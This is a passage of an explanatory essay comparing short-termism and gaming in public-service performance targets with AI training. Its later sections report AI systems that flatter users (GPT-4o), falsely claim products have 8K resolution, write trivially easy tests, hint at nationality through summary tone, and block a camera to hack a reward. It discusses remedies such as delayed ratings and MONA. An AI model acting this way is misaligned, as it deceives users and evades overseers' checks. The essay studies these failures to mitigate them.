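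A later study, Choi's *Included To Be Excluded*, looks at this practice directly. In 1999 Texas began to count special education students' scores in the ratings, which put more pressure on schools with many such students. Choi compared these schools with others before and after the change. For every additional 10 percentage points of students in special education, the share of special education students who took the tests fell by 7 to 10 points, because schools exempted more of them, starting with those with the lowest past scores. Special education students' high school graduation rate fell by 0.7 points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points. The comparison assumes that outcomes at the two sets of schools would otherwise have followed similar trends.

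A short-term target caused these students long-term harm, but this was not quite what Smith called myopia. Schools removed students from the figures and then seem to have given them less help, which is closer to gaming than to simply putting quick work ahead of slow work. The distinction matters for remedies because a longer-term target would not have stopped schools from exempting students, whereas a rule against exemptions might have. Texas did ban most exemptions in 2001, but at the same time it introduced an alternative test whose results did not count towards the ratings. According to Choi, schools could then enter low-scoring students for that test, so the schools' incentives hardly changed.

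Deming and colleagues compared schools under more and less pressure within one system, so their results do not show whether Texas students would have been better off without any ratings. Mansfield and Slichter (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, come closer to answering that question. They estimated that each year of exposure to such programmes in the United States added about 0.02 years to students' eventual time in education. At that rate, ten years of exposure would add about a fifth of a year. This is a small average gain, and students like those in Choi's study could still have lost out.

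## Does the comparison with AI systems hold?

The comparison holds better for the effects than for the causes. Training can push an AI system towards results that look good now and turn out badly later, but a system in training does not have the career worries of the managers Smith describes.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that most current AI methods optimize a metric, which makes the familiar problems with metrics more serious. One such problem is an emphasis on the short term, since clicks and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than trust. Google, for example, treated hours of viewing as a sign that people were happy with YouTube. According to a former engineer there, this measure favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believed that other media were lying watched more YouTube.

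Some of their examples are not myopia in Smith's sense. The American bank Wells Fargo took sales of additional products to customers as a sign of long-term relationships, and put heavy pressure on staff to make those sales. Staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Smith would probably have called this measure fixation or misrepresentation, because each account was worthless as a sign of a relationship from the day it was opened.

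Thomas and Uminsky also use the NHS as an example, but of gaming. Their source, Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), divides gaming into three types known from Soviet planning: holding back to keep next year's target low, bunching just at the target, and neglecting whatever the target leaves out. Short-term thinking is not a separate type. In one of Bevan and Hood's cases, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Although the harm took time to appear, the case is mainly one of tunnel vision, because a longer-term target for new patients would not have protected the follow-ups.

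Bevan and Hood cite Smith's 1995 article among several works on the incentive to cheat. Thomas and Uminsky base their argument on Goodhart's law, so the link between Smith's list and their account of AI is indirect.

### Myopia and the four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants:

- Regressional: anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones.
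- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Adversarial: someone else, with different goals, breaks the link.

None of these categories is defined by time. Manheim and Garrabrant mention "myopic consideration of goals" in their conclusion as a source of errors in machine learning, but they do not make it a category.

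The invented health authority fits the adversarial variant best. This year's health total may be a good guide to long-term health as long as all authorities spend a similar share of their budgets on prevention. If managers' pay depends on the total, they have a reason to cut that share, and the total stops being a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

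### Developers and benchmarks

AI companies resemble Smith's managers quite closely. Benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, influence which systems customers buy and which companies investors fund, so companies have a reason to work on whatever the benchmarks measure.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated this process with six imaginary developers over 40 monthly rounds. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated customers did, and less to communication or safety, depending on the stage of the run. Keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses because they built the mismatch into the model. They also measured the gap between scores and satisfaction in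 the same month, so it is closer to tunnel vision than to myopia.

Software is a better test of the comparison, because programmers have to keep changing code after it is written. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own to complete a software task. Benchmarks usually score its work with automated tests, which check what the code does today.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the changes by AI agents that had passed the tests of one popular benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. A maintainer could see those errors the same day, so they are evidence of weak tests rather than myopia.

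Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether code written by an agent is harder to build on than code written by a human. They removed the contents of some functions from existing software, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the same tests as the original human code. An agent then had to make a further change, starting from either the human version or the agent's version. If the two versions were equally easy to build on, the agent should have succeeded equally often with each.

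Patel and colleagues compared four models on four benchmarks, and success was lower with the agent's code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, success was as high or higher, though the largest gain came from only 16 tasks. Standard measures of code quality mostly did not explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted the difference better.

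Problems also build up when agents extend their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages. One problem began with a tool for searching Python files and later added other programming languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python would have to rewrite much of it later. In 77 per cent of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex, and the share of redundant code grew in 75.5 per cent. Human projects deteriorated less often and by less. Instructions to write good code improved the first version but did not slow the deterioration.

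These two studies are the closest parallel to myopia at this level, because the tests miss a problem that appears only in later work. They do not show that pressure to score well on benchmarks caused the problem, since neither compared agents trained under different rewards. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* were also told only to solve the current stage, so some of the decline may come from not knowing what later stages would require.

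### A short horizon or an early score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score for them, called the reward signal. Training adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. This can favour the short term if later rewards count for too little, or if the score arrives before anyone knows the consequences.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one year away counts for 0.9 of its value, a reward two years away for 0.81, and so on. In the invented health example, treatment is worth 1 unit at once. Prevention's ten yearly benefits of 0.3 units begin after two years, so its value is

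0.3 × (γ² + γ³ + … + γ¹¹)

where γ is the discount factor. At 0.9 this comes to about 1.58, so a system trained on the example should choose prevention. At 0.5 it comes to about 0.15, and the system should choose treatment. The two are equal at about 0.83.

Now suppose the system gets a single score at the end of the first year. Prevention adds nothing to that score, and raising the discount factor to 1 makes no difference because there is no later reward to count. The developers would need to score the system later, or estimate the later benefits and include them in the score.

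The harm from either fault depends partly on how strongly training optimizes the measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which resources are limited and a proxy covers only some of the things that matter. In this model, fully maximizing the proxy reduces everything it omits to the lowest possible level. A manager who cares about patients may stop well short of that, but training may continue as long as the score keeps rising.

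Even so, the total can improve. Neth gives an example with two good things, which could stand for health now and health later. If they start at 3 each, maximizing only the first raises it to about 4.25 and reduces the second to 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start at 2 each, the end result is the same, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. A short-term target can therefore eliminate the long-term good and still leave people slightly better off than before, though far worse off than they would be with the best possible total of about 6.6.

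### Ratings given too soon

A well-known case of early scoring is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in spring 2025 because it flattered users. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. The company's training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. OpenAI said it would change its feedback collection to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

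This is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled test. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the launch, but good ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to release it. The problem was measure fixation to the extent that testers could see it immediately, and myopia to the extent that users enjoyed the flattery and suffered from it later.

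Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delaying the rating. They trained small language models to advise customers of an imaginary online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the chatbot which ones had it. In the usual method, an evaluator rates the conversation straight after the customer decides, so the rating depends on how the evaluator expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In the alternative, the evaluator rates the conversation after a simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training.

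When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Liang and colleagues tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who did not know at first whether their purchases were suitable. The researchers gave −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, with the cheapest suitable item scoring highest.

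| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on the immediate ratings alone. Liang and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence than the studies of public services, because they changed when the rating was given and compared the results. But the delay was only a few minutes and the outcome was simple to simulate. They accept that complicated processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Nobody can yet be sure that a simulation of fifteen years of someone's health would be accurate enough to train on.

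### Myopia as a safeguard

Some AI safety researchers want training to be short-sighted because they worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting the fact that it is off. A system trained only on the immediate reward for each action has no incentive to disable the sensor for the sake of that later step.

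Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their method sets the discount factor to 0. This alone would make the system useless for long tasks, so an overseer also judges how useful each action is likely to be later and adds that judgement to the immediate reward. The system can still learn to do things that help later, provided the overseer can see why they would.

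They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA its decisions did not depend on nationality.
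- In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network on the box task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from their released data that ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA never led to it. That result relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath used an overseer that had learned from examples, reward hacking was still absent, but the best run did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect one. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better.

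MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that experts at first took for a mistake, played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as flattery, so it would not have fixed the flattery in GPT-4o.

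The overseer's approval works much like Smith's process measures. Both reward an action now for a benefit expected later, and both go wrong if the expectation is wrong. Both can also be gamed. Health officials in Ethiopia reported vaccinations that had not happened, and a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is.

The two cases differ in how they can use later results. A health department can check its vaccination programme against later cases of disease and adjust the credit it gives the programme. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on the observed results of an AI system's actions, because this can bring reward hacking back. In the loan task, they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the hints about nationality returned.

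That puts them at odds with Liang and colleagues, who want evaluators to see outcomes before they judge. The better choice probably depends on the system. If a shopping chatbot makes a false claim about a television, the customer can discover it when the television arrives, so waiting for the outcome helps. But if a system can interfere with how people measure the outcome, waiting gives it more to gain by interfering. Smith noticed a similar trade-off among managers. Long careers reduce myopia but make gaming more worthwhile.

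### No careers to protect

The comparison is weakest on motives. Smith attributes myopia partly to the fact that managers may move on before the results of their work arrive. Bevan and Hood add that English health managers faced a growing risk of dismissal for poor scores. A model in training has no career, so neither motive applies to it. If it favours the short term, the reason is probably the reward signal or discount factor that its developers chose.

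Some remedies are easier with AI systems. A government that wants managers to think further ahead has to change contracts and promotion, then wait years to see whether it worked. A developer can change the discount factor or the timing of the ratings, train the model again and compare the two versions, as Liang and colleagues did. But the people who make that choice have careers, as managers do, and they may need a good benchmark score before the next round of funding.
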